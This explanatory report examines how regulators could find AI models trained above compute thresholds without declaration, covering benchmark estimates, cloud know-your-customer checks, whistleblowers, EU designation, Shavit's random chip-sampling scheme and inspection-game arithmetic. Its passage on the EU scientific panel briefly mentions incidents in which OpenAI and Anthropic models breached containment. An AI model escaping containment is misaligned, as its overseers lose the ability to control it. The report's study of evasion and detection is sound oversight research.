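The researchers did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1. These models' scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, so a curve drawn from ordinary models would probably overstate their training compute. Epoch AI listed o1 and o3 because OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It judged that the smaller versions, such as o3-mini, were probably below the line. Erben and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released reasoning models by 2025. The method therefore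 excludes many of the models a regulator would most want to check.

Developers can also manipulate benchmark evidence by making a model underperform or keeping it off the leaderboards. Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores for spot checks on models that are supposed to be clearly below the threshold. That is probably their best use, because a very large discrepancy would still be visible even if the estimate were off by several times.

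### Clusters, chip sales and electricity

An authority can gather evidence about hardware before a model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some owners publicize their purchases, as Meta did when it announced it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A law could also require owners to report their clusters, or chip companies to report large sales. A regulator could look for unreported clusters using satellite images and energy data, though Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

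The size of cluster worth looking for depends on the threshold. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 of them would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days, and Meta's 350,000 would reach it in about 20 hours. A map of very large clusters would therefore include Meta but could miss many smaller owners able to cross the threshold.

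The former US reporting threshold for clusters, equal to about 100,000 H100s, was also too high to catch every run above 10^26 operations. A cluster a third of that size could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and its owner would not have had to report it.

Electricity and spending are good evidence of a company's total capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the latest figure into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 imply a broadly similar estimate.

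They are much weaker evidence of any particular training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which is less than 0.05% of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The same amount would stand out in the accounts of a small start-up.

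Power use is also a poor way to find small runs. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, 3,200 H100s would draw about 3.5 megawatts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which hold AI chips. A search for sites above 10 megawatts would return hundreds of ordinary data centres and could still miss a run that draws 3.5.

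An authority has little chance of detecting training outside monitored facilities unless it physically inspects a sample of chips. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no records to follow.

### The population outside the leading laboratories

An authority could save a lot of work if it only had to watch a few rich laboratories. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column gives each laboratory's share of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide.

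| User | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All other uses | about 9.9 million | | 62% |

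The world total is uncertain. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, and the estimate of 16 million in operation is based on an installation time of three months. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the five laboratories used about half of them.

Much of the remainder is not used to train large models. Epoch AI suggests that it includes less prominent language-model companies, services that run freely available models, and work on images, robotics, biology and recommendation systems. Some of it belongs to Google and Meta, which use many chips outside their AI laboratories.

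But a small part of the remainder could train many models above the line. If 1% of it (99,000 H100 equivalents) ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train 30 models at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers knew of that many models above the line in April 2025. This is an estimate of capacity and not evidence that anyone is training such models, but it means watching the five laboratories would not be enough.

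The leading laboratories may come to use a larger share of the world's computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together hold 20% of it quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. Over the same period, the amount available to everyone else still grows more than elevenfold.

### Know-your-customer checks

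Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may know about a large training run long before any regulator does. Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must. Their proposal would set the threshold in total operations, initially at about the level used to train GPT-4.

A cloud company would convert the chip-hours it already records for billing into operations. It might warn a customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity check would lose access. The check would cover the company's registration, directors, ultimate owners and reason for needing the chips, and the cloud company would compare the answers with government registries. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for example because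 the source of its funding was unclear.

A regulator would need more than those high-risk reports to find undeclared models, since most developers who miscount or overlook a rule would look respectable. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could check the identity records when it suspected a company, or set rules on which cases the cloud provider must report.

Egan and Heim expect most customers either to pass the threshold at the outset or never to come near it, because the amounts of compute used in AI differ widely. This was plausible in 2023, when only a handful of models had used as much compute as GPT-4, but the number of customers around that level has probably grown since.

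Rented compute also overstates training compute, because developers run experiments and repeat failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that total use is two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer who rented 10^25 FLOP might have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^24. Flagging that customer for an identity check would be a false alarm, though a minor one apart from the loss of privacy.

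Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. When the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. Under the proposed scheme, a developer that bought compute equal to 49% of the threshold from each of three cloud companies would have almost one and a half times the threshold without setting off any warning.

Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large, connected cluster, which discourages them from splitting a training run between companies at the same time. But a developer could still use several companies one after another, by training at one cloud company for a month, saving the model and continuing at another.

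Cloud companies could catch a developer that splits its orders among them by comparing their customer lists. US competition law may restrict such exchanges, but Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. The comparison would still fail if the developer used a different shell company for each order. A developer that owned its chips would not be a cloud customer, so the scheme would cover it only if lawmakers extended the duties to internal use.

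The banking precedent also suggests that the duty would achieve little without penalties. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and so did attempts at evasion.

The United States adopted part of this idea for AI. According to Erben and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. That requirement ended with the order. An earlier order against malicious cyber activity, which President Trump signed in 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. Egan and Heim suggested building on that order, but it is unclear whether it has led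 to any requirement now in force. Even if it has, knowing who opened an account would not reveal what that person trained.

### What cloud companies can infer about the work

Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer was training a model or running one for its users. A cloud company can look for further evidence without reading the customer's code or data. Erben and colleagues would treat sustained access to tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network as evidence of a large training run. A more precise method would examine activity across the cluster or on individual machines and classify it with fixed rules or a trained model.

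The cloud company could estimate the size of the run by applying the hardware method to the chips it rented out. Records of data traffic within and between chips would give a more precise estimate, but still only an upper limit. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which is designed to hide a customer's data even from them, so an authority might have to rely on the order and the bill.

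Even a fairly good classifier could produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 customers rent enough chips for a run above the threshold and 50 of them carry one out. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 45 of those 50, but also 45 of the other 450.

Newer training methods may make it harder to tell training from serving users. Erben and colleagues describe methods in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. The developer has to run the model a great deal during training, so the work can look much like serving users.

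### Reports from insiders

An engineer who worked on a training run may know that the company reported only half its chip-hours or never declared an internal model. No other sign in the table would reveal this so directly. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting employees who report violations, at both developers and cloud companies. Egan and Heim also propose paying rewards, as US law does for tips about money laundering.

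The EU has opened several channels for such reports. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission had launched a confidential whistleblower tool and that the AI Office was to gain 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also reports a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on another developer's general-purpose model. Those companies can easily notice that the developer has failed to supply documents, but they are unlikely to know if its compute total is wrong.

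An insider can also be mistaken. Someone who has seen only one stage of training may not know the total compute, and a sincere employee may count synthetic data or failed runs differently from the regulator. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. Many employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where an EU law may do little to protect them from losing their jobs.

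### Designation and panel alerts in the EU

In the EU, a sign of an undeclared model can eventually lead the Commission to designate that model as presenting systemic risk. *Recital 113*, reproduced by DATUREX (2024), describes this power. No presumption applies to a model below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission has to show from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

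The criteria in Better Regulation's version of *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and how widely people use the model. The Commission may also infer compute from other variables, such as the estimated cost of training, as Epoch AI did for Mistral Large. It can therefore use several of the imperfect signs described above as part of its case.

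A scientific panel can also bring a model to the Commission's attention. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model, so the procedure is a two-stage screen. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts to the panel on 1 June. Specialists who follow the field might well notice an unusually capable small model that a compute threshold misses, though they too are more likely to notice models that are already public.

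A provider cannot quickly undo a mistaken designation through the reassessment procedure. The text of Article 52 published by the European Commission says the provider must wait at least six months to request reassessment, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

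The Commission's own pages do not confirm that it has used its power of designation or that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work since a special meeting on 9 October, which included contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Regulators already knew both companies well, so this work did not test whether the panel can find an overlooked developer.

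The page mentions no alerts or designations. Some may have existed, but the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work. Online claims that the Commission designated models in 2026 remain unconfirmed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal Commission document had given lower priority to the rules on criteria for designation. The Commission can still rely on Annex XIII as it stands, but may find a contested designation harder to defend without more detailed criteria.

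## What can random inspection detect?

Random inspection gives every item on the inspector's list a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone suspects it. It can therefore find a developer that an authority relying on signs such as benchmark scores or cloud bills would miss because the developer leaves none. However, it can only find what is on the list. It works well for finding a large training run among many chips, but badly for finding one undeclared developer among many.

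### The chance of drawing a violator

Suppose a list contains N items, d of them are violators, and an inspector draws n different items at random. The chance that the first draw misses every violator is (N − d)/N. If it does, N − 1 items remain, including all d violators, so the chance that the next draw also misses is (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these chances over all n draws gives the chance of missing every violator. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one:

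chance of drawing a violator = 1 − [(N − d)/N] × [(N − d − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

If the sample is small compared with the list, each fraction is close to 1 − d/N, so

chance of drawing a violator ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

Suppose 5% of 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden training run. A random sample of 59 chips would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one of them. The same sample size would be enough for ten million chips if 5% of them had taken part, because only the proportion matters.

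Now suppose that exactly one of 200 developers has an undeclared model above the threshold. An inspector who visits n developers has an n/200 chance of visiting that one, so she needs 190 visits for a 95% chance, only 10 fewer than visiting them all. The approximation fails here, giving only 61% for 190 visits, because it allows for drawing the same developer twice.

Sampling developers would be less useful than sampling chips even if violations were equally common. If 10 of the 200 developers (again 5%) were violators, 51 visits would give a 95% chance of including at least one. But the ten violations are separate, and 51 visits would reach only two or three of them on average. The 5,000 chips all belong to the same training run, so finding one can lead the inspector to the whole violation.

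Both calculations assume that the inspector recognises every violator she inspects. If her test has a sensitivity of 0.5, she needs 119 chips instead of 59. Among the developers, even 200 visits would give her only a 50% chance of finding the single violator.

### How Shavit would inspect chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, works out how inspectors could apply this arithmetic to AI training. The scheme would let a government check that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Rival governments could use it to check each other.

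Each chip would carry firmware, or built-in software, that interrupts the chip's work at random moments to copy the part of the model in its memory. The firmware would turn this snapshot into a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot's contents, and store the hash where the chip's owner could not alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

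The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the settings, the training data in the order it was used and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would draw chips at random from a register of owners. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for physical tampering. They could do this at the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.

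The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. To check the record without exposing trade secrets, the two sides would use an isolated computing cluster that both trust. The cluster would repeat short segments of training, compare the results with the record and the fingerprint, and report only whether they match. It could also calculate the run's total compute or test the finished model, so the scheme could enforce either a compute or a capability threshold.

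To hide a run, a developer would have to conceal it on every chip involved. If inspectors selected even one of those chips, they would find either a fingerprint that matches no honest record or signs of tampering.

### The equation and its results

Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors need to sample. With his monitoring period written as M, the equation is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × (M ÷ T)

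where

- s is the number of chips to sample in each monitoring period
- p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the total number of chips
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves in a day
- M is the length of a monitoring period in days.

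This is the approximate sampling formula solved for the sample size. H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing it by C gives the share of chips involved, d/N. The factor 1 − e^(−f × M) is the chance that one of those chips saved a snapshot during the monitoring period, which acts as the test's sensitivity. The last factor, M ÷ T, spreads the sampling over all the monitoring periods in a long run.

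For a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, Shavit assumes H100 chips working at full speed, 30 days of training and an average of one snapshot every ten days. The run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of a population of 100,000. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so a random draw yields evidence 3.6% of the time. About 63 draws every 30 days give a 90% chance of detection. Shavit's total is 771 a year. (His equation gives 758 if one applies it exactly, but the difference is too small to matter.)

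| Size of run (FLOP) | Samples a year among 100,000 chips | Samples a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors can find a very large run with a few dozen samples, but they would have to examine about a quarter of all chips each year to find a run the size of GPT-3 (top row). The scheme therefore does little to detect small models made capable by better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors looking for that capability need about nine times as many samples after two years, even if the number of chips stays the same.

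Developers cannot easily avoid detection by changing how they spread out the work. Training on fewer chips for longer lowers the chance that inspectors will sample one of them in any given period, but gives inspectors more periods in which to sample. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

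Several companies could instead each contribute a few chips to a shared run, which would defeat an inspector who sampled chips from only one company. Shavit proposes treating all the companies' chips as one population, which for an international agreement could mean every AI chip in the world. This is why the right-hand column of the table matters.

Inspections are also less likely to catch runs just above the threshold, because a snapshot proves a violation only if the run had already passed H when the chip saved it. The 90% figure therefore applies to runs of at least twice H. To have the same chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to halve H in the equation, which would roughly double the sample to about 1,500 a year.

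### How many inspectors it would take

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, to allow for several years of growth. Monitoring them would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, and he expected each inspector to do at least 1,000.

The equation gives about 124,000 samples a year, which would take about 124 inspectors, if we use Epoch AI's figure of 16 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025 and keep his other assumptions. This is lower than his estimate because his ten million faster chips were equivalent to 30 million H100s. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 12,000 samples and a dozen inspectors would be enough.

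These figures could be too high or too low. A run at 40% of full speed would need two and a half times as many chips, which would reduce the 124,000 samples to about 49,000. The world's computing power has probably grown since the end of 2025, which would increase the number of samples proportionally. A developer could also use fewer chips by choosing the fastest available, which would increase the number of samples unless inspectors sampled fast chips more often.

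Investigating false alarms would add to the work. If one chip in 1,000 held a fingerprint that its honest owner could not explain, perhaps because someone had lost a file, 124,000 samples would produce about 124 false alarms a year.

### What the scheme still lacks

Shavit's design has several unsolved problems. He wrote in 2023 that many of the AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. The missing features included firmware for logging snapshots, a restriction to approved versions of that firmware, and packaging that shows tampering. Nvidia had already used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, and major chip designers had agreed to adopt a common security component called Caliptra.

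Checking the training records may be harder than building the chips. Researchers had developed methods for proving who trained a model, but others had found ways to defeat those methods. Shavit's proposal needs a stronger method, because a cheating developer knows the true record and might spend more on forging another than it spent on the original training. He left this as an open problem.

A chip also cannot easily detect whether it is training a model or running other heavy computation, such as a climate simulation. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors could vouch only for the others.

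A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can run a calculation without letting the machine's owner interfere. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe enclaves as widely available on ordinary processors but inconsistently supported on specialised AI chips. Shavit's scheme does not strictly need enclaves on every chip, but it does need hardware that can prove what software it is running, and enclaves provide such proof.

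Jin and colleagues built a prototype, AFTUNE, that applies random checks to a smaller problem. A customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model normally cannot see whether the company did the work as agreed. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company stores the results at the edges of each block and sends the customer fingerprints of those results. Later, the customer chooses some blocks at random, and a secure enclave on an ordinary processor recalculates them. The company cannot prepare for the check because it has already committed to its results when it learns which blocks the customer chose, at the start of the audit.

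The same sampling formula applies here. If the company had tampered with 1% of the blocks, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance would be only 3% if it had altered a single block out of 10,000. Jin and colleagues tested the system on real enclave hardware with several open models and found that it slowed training only modestly. A regulator could take this as evidence that random checks on training are technically possible. The system could not find an undeclared run, because the customer has to know about the training and the cloud company has to record it from the start.

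### Nuclear inspections as a precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, already carries out inspections at randomly chosen dates and times, giving sites little notice (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021, *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*). One aim is to check that declared facilities are not also used for undeclared purposes.

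The agency also samples items within a site, such as containers of nuclear material. It measures success by the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. Shavit's approach is similar but uses the number of chips needed for a large run instead of the number of items needed for a significant quantity. In both cases, inspectors design the sample to catch a large violation and accept that they may miss a small one.

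The nuclear inspection system is fairly small. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, only some of them random. In 2024, the IAEA carried out slightly more than 3,000 at over 1,300 sites, or a little over two per site. The agency also uses evidence from other sources. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

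Shavit compares his 232 inspectors with the 280 who were active at the IAEA in 2021, but their workloads may differ. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which is about 50 days each if their number had not changed much. A chip inspector with the same time in the field would have to check 20 chips a day to reach 1,000 a year. That seems feasible if the chips are in one large data centre or come to a central site, but not if the inspector has to travel to a different building for every few chips.

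Random inspection of declared sites has a serious weakness because it can miss secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an earlier version of the IAEA's inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. To find secret sites, inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies, which is a form of targeted screening.

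Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest version of the system. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and his count can't include undetected ones.

For AI chips, a chip missing from the register is the equivalent of a secret nuclear site. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. But the register would have to be nearly complete. If it omitted only 0.1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, the missing chips would be equivalent to 16,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days at 40% of full speed. Inspectors could not detect that run by sampling registered chips, even if they checked every one.

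Inspectors also need permission to enter. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. Shavit would treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That may work for a company under national law, but an international agency has no power of its own to force entry to a data centre.

### When the risk of inspection deters

Inspections can also prevent violations by making them too risky. Suppose a developer cares only about the expected financial result. Breaking the rule is a bad bet when

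probability of inspection × sensitivity of the test × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a developer would save €2 million by hiding a model and faces a penalty of €15 million if the authority finds out. The authority's test has a sensitivity of 0.8. Random inspection deters the developer if the probability of being inspected is more than 2 ÷ (0.8 × 15), or one in six. With 200 developers, the authority would have to inspect 34 a year.

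Those 34 inspections would have only a 14% chance of catching one particular violator, and it would take 190 to have a 95% chance of even visiting it. So random inspection of developers is a poor way to find a rare violator, though it may still deter one effectively. Random tax audits serve a similar purpose.

The authority can cheaply raise its chance of catching a violation by requiring developers to keep their records for longer. If a violation remains visible for five years and the authority draws a new random sample each year, that chance rises from 14% to 52%, provided the test's errors are independent from year to year.

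Deterrence fails if a developer gains enough from hiding the model. If the gain were €50 million, even inspecting every developer every year would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be at most €12 million. The authority would need a larger penalty, such as banning the developer's products from the market. Deterrence also does not work on a developer that has miscounted its compute or does not know that the rule exists. Developers respond to the risk they believe they face, so an authority that does not publicise its inspections may catch some violators but deter few.

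### Why it pays to be unpredictable

The calculation so far assumes a fixed inspection rate, but an authority may inspect less when violations seem rare, and developers may exploit this. Game theorists call such situations inspection games, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir wrote a well-known survey of them. Nuclear inspectors have long used the idea, and an IAEA technical manual includes game-theoretic results among its methods for choosing sample sizes.

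A simple version has one authority and one developer, whose figures are the same as before. An inspection costs the authority €0.2 million, and an undetected violation causes €10 million of harm. The table gives each side's expected result in millions of euros, excluding any income the authority receives from fines.

| | Authority inspects | Authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, authority −0.2 | Developer 0, authority 0 |
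| Developer violates | Developer −10, authority −2.2 | Developer +2, authority −10 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the authority always inspects, the developer complies, and the authority could then save money by not inspecting. If the authority never inspects, the developer violates, and the authority would do better to inspect. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The authority inspects one time in six, so the developer gains nothing on average by violating. The developer violates one time in 40, so the authority gains nothing on average by inspecting more or less often.

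Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to one in 12 but leaves the violation rate at one in 40, because the authority responds to the higher penalty by inspecting less. If the authority instead announces in advance that it will inspect slightly more than one developer in six, and always keeps to that rate, every developer that believes the announcement does better by complying. A public lottery would make the announcement easier to believe, since anyone could check that the authority had drawn the promised number of names.

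The authority should announce the inspection rate but keep the dates secret. Suppose the evidence of a violation lasts 30 days and the authority makes four visits a year. If the visits come at the end of each quarter, a developer can start just after one visit and remove the evidence before the next, so the chance of detection is zero. If the authority picks each date independently at random, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is 1 − (335/365)^4, or 29%. Krieger and colleagues use the same quantity, how long misuse leaves traces at a site, to plan nuclear inspections. Short notice also matters, because a developer that gets ten days' warning and can remove the evidence in that time is exposed for only 20 days, which lowers the chance of detection to 20%.

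## How do the three strategies compare on the same population?

Universal screening finds the most targets, but targeted screening can find most of them with far fewer tests. Random screening finds few targets for the number of tests it uses. Targeted screening depends on the quality of the signs used to flag models, and an authority that tests only flagged models cannot measure that quality. Adding a small random sample of the other models helps, though less than one might expect.

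### The same 1,000 models

In the same invented year, developers release 1,000 models, 20 of them above the threshold (the targets), and the authority's test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose the authority tests only the models flagged by an easily checked sign, such as benchmark rank, which flags 80% of the targets and 10% of the other models. The authority then runs 114 tests, on 16 targets and 98 other models.

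On average, the test correctly identifies 14.4 of the 16 flagged targets and gives false positives for 4.9 of the 98 other flagged models. The authority misses 5.6 targets, because the filter does not flag 4 and another 1.6 test negative. The table compares these results with those from testing every model, testing 114 at random, and adding a random tenth of the 886 unflagged models to the targeted tests.

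| Strategy | Tests run | Targets found | Targets missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Random | 114 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Targeted | 114 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Targeted, plus a random tenth of the rest | 203 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 61% |

With the same number of tests, targeted screening finds seven times as many targets as random screening. Random screening would need 800 tests to find the same 14.4 targets. Each flag is also more reliable under targeted screening, because 14% of the models it selects for testing are targets, compared with 2% of all models. Testing the remaining 886 models would find only 3.6 more targets, or one for every 246 tests.

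Police searches show a similar pattern. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers frisked more than 40% of even the people least likely to carry a weapon. They could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer searches by frisking only people at high risk of carrying one.

These gains depend on the filter's accuracy, which people can badly overestimate. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, cite an estimate that the US system for picking out risky passengers would select 90% to 96% of terrorists. On 11 September 2001, it flagged 6 of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. If the filter for AI models flagged only 32% of targets, the authority would find 5.8 of the 20. That is still better than random selection, but the authority might believe it was finding nearly all the targets.

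### Why targeted screening usually has two stages

To flag 114 models, the authority has to check all 1,000 for the sign. The filter is therefore a universal screen with a poor but inexpensive test, and most targeted screening is two-stage screening. Tips from employees are an exception because nobody collects them systematically for every model.

Suppose the filter costs €100 per model and the full test €50,000. Two-stage screening would cost €5.8 million, compared with €50 million for testing every model. Universal testing would find 3.6 more targets, at an extra cost of about €12 million each.

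Other regulators work this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and does a more thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

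The second stage can also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI developers. They recommend the lowest level, which relies more on information from the company, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they want auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. A developer that the filter wrongly places in the lower group would then still receive some scrutiny.

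Whether to spend money on the filter, the test or a basic check for everyone depends on how good each already is. The model that Martonosi and Barnett built for airports can be written as

chance of detection = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × [C + (1 − C) × r]

where p₁ is the chance that the basic check detects a target, p₂ is the chance that the full test does, C is the share of targets the filter flags, and r is the share of unflagged cases that get the full test at random. With no basic check, a p₂ of 0.90, a C of 0.80 and an r of 0.10, the chance is 74%, which gives the 14.8 targets in the table's last row.

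Martonosi and Barnett conclude that improving the basic check for all passengers might help more than improving the profile by the same amount. They assume that the full search includes the basic check, so a better basic check improves both. This reasoning does not apply to the invented AI case, where the full test is already good. Without the random sample, raising the filter's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 would find 1.8 more targets, and a perfect full test would find 1.6 more. A basic check that caught 10% of the unflagged targets would find only 0.4 more.

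### What a random sample of the unflagged can show

The random tenth adds 89 tests but finds only about 0.4 targets on average. About two-thirds of the time, the sample contains no targets, even though the filter has missed four. An authority could easily mistake this for proof that its filter works.

A sample with no targets supports a much weaker conclusion. If a share s of the unflagged models were targets, the chance of drawing 89 models with no targets would be roughly (1 − s)^89, which falls to 5% when s is about 3%. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% of the unflagged models, or 30, are targets that the filter missed. It has found about 14 targets and cannot rule out that it missed twice as many.

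A common shortcut for this limit is 3 divided by the sample size. Here it gives 30 models, slightly above the exact figure of 27, because the sample is a noticeable share of a short list. The next table uses exact calculations and assumes that the authority recognises every target it draws.

| Unflagged models tested | Chance of drawing at least one of the four missed targets | Most missed targets consistent with a clean sample (95% confidence) |
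|---|---|---|
| 89 | 35% | 27 |
| 200 | 64% | 11 |
| 300 | 81% | 7 |
| 467 | 95% | 3 |

The authority would have to test more than half of the unflagged models to be fairly sure of noticing that the filter misses four targets, which would give up much of the saving from targeting. It would also have to investigate false alarms before calling any sample clean, since 89 tests will wrongly flag about four models.

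A small sample is more useful for detecting a filter that has failed badly. If the filter caught only 32% of targets, as the airport system did in 2001, it would leave 13 or 14 unflagged, and a random sample of a tenth would include at least one of them about three times in four. The authority could also learn from one missed target what its filter overlooks, such as distilled models, and then search for others of the same kind.

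Repeating the sample also helps. Over five years, samples of 89 would draw about two missed targets in total, and the chance of drawing none would fall to 12%. But combining the years assumes that the filter performs equally well in each, which is doubtful for AI models because training methods change so quickly.

The authority can draw more missed targets with 89 tests by sampling more heavily from models just below the filter's cut-off. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* represents testing that favours people with symptoms by counting each infected person several times. If the authority's sampling made each missed target three times as likely to be drawn as a harmless model, 89 tests would draw about 1.2 missed targets instead of 0.4. But the authority would have to record each model's chance of selection to estimate the total number missed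 from the sample.

Random tests also reach developers that have learned how to avoid the filter. Martonosi and Barnett discuss an argument by Chakrabarti and Strauss that a terrorist group could send members on harmless flights until it found one whom the system did not flag. A developer might do the same with several versions of a model. If each version independently had an 80% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of ten would escape would be 89%.

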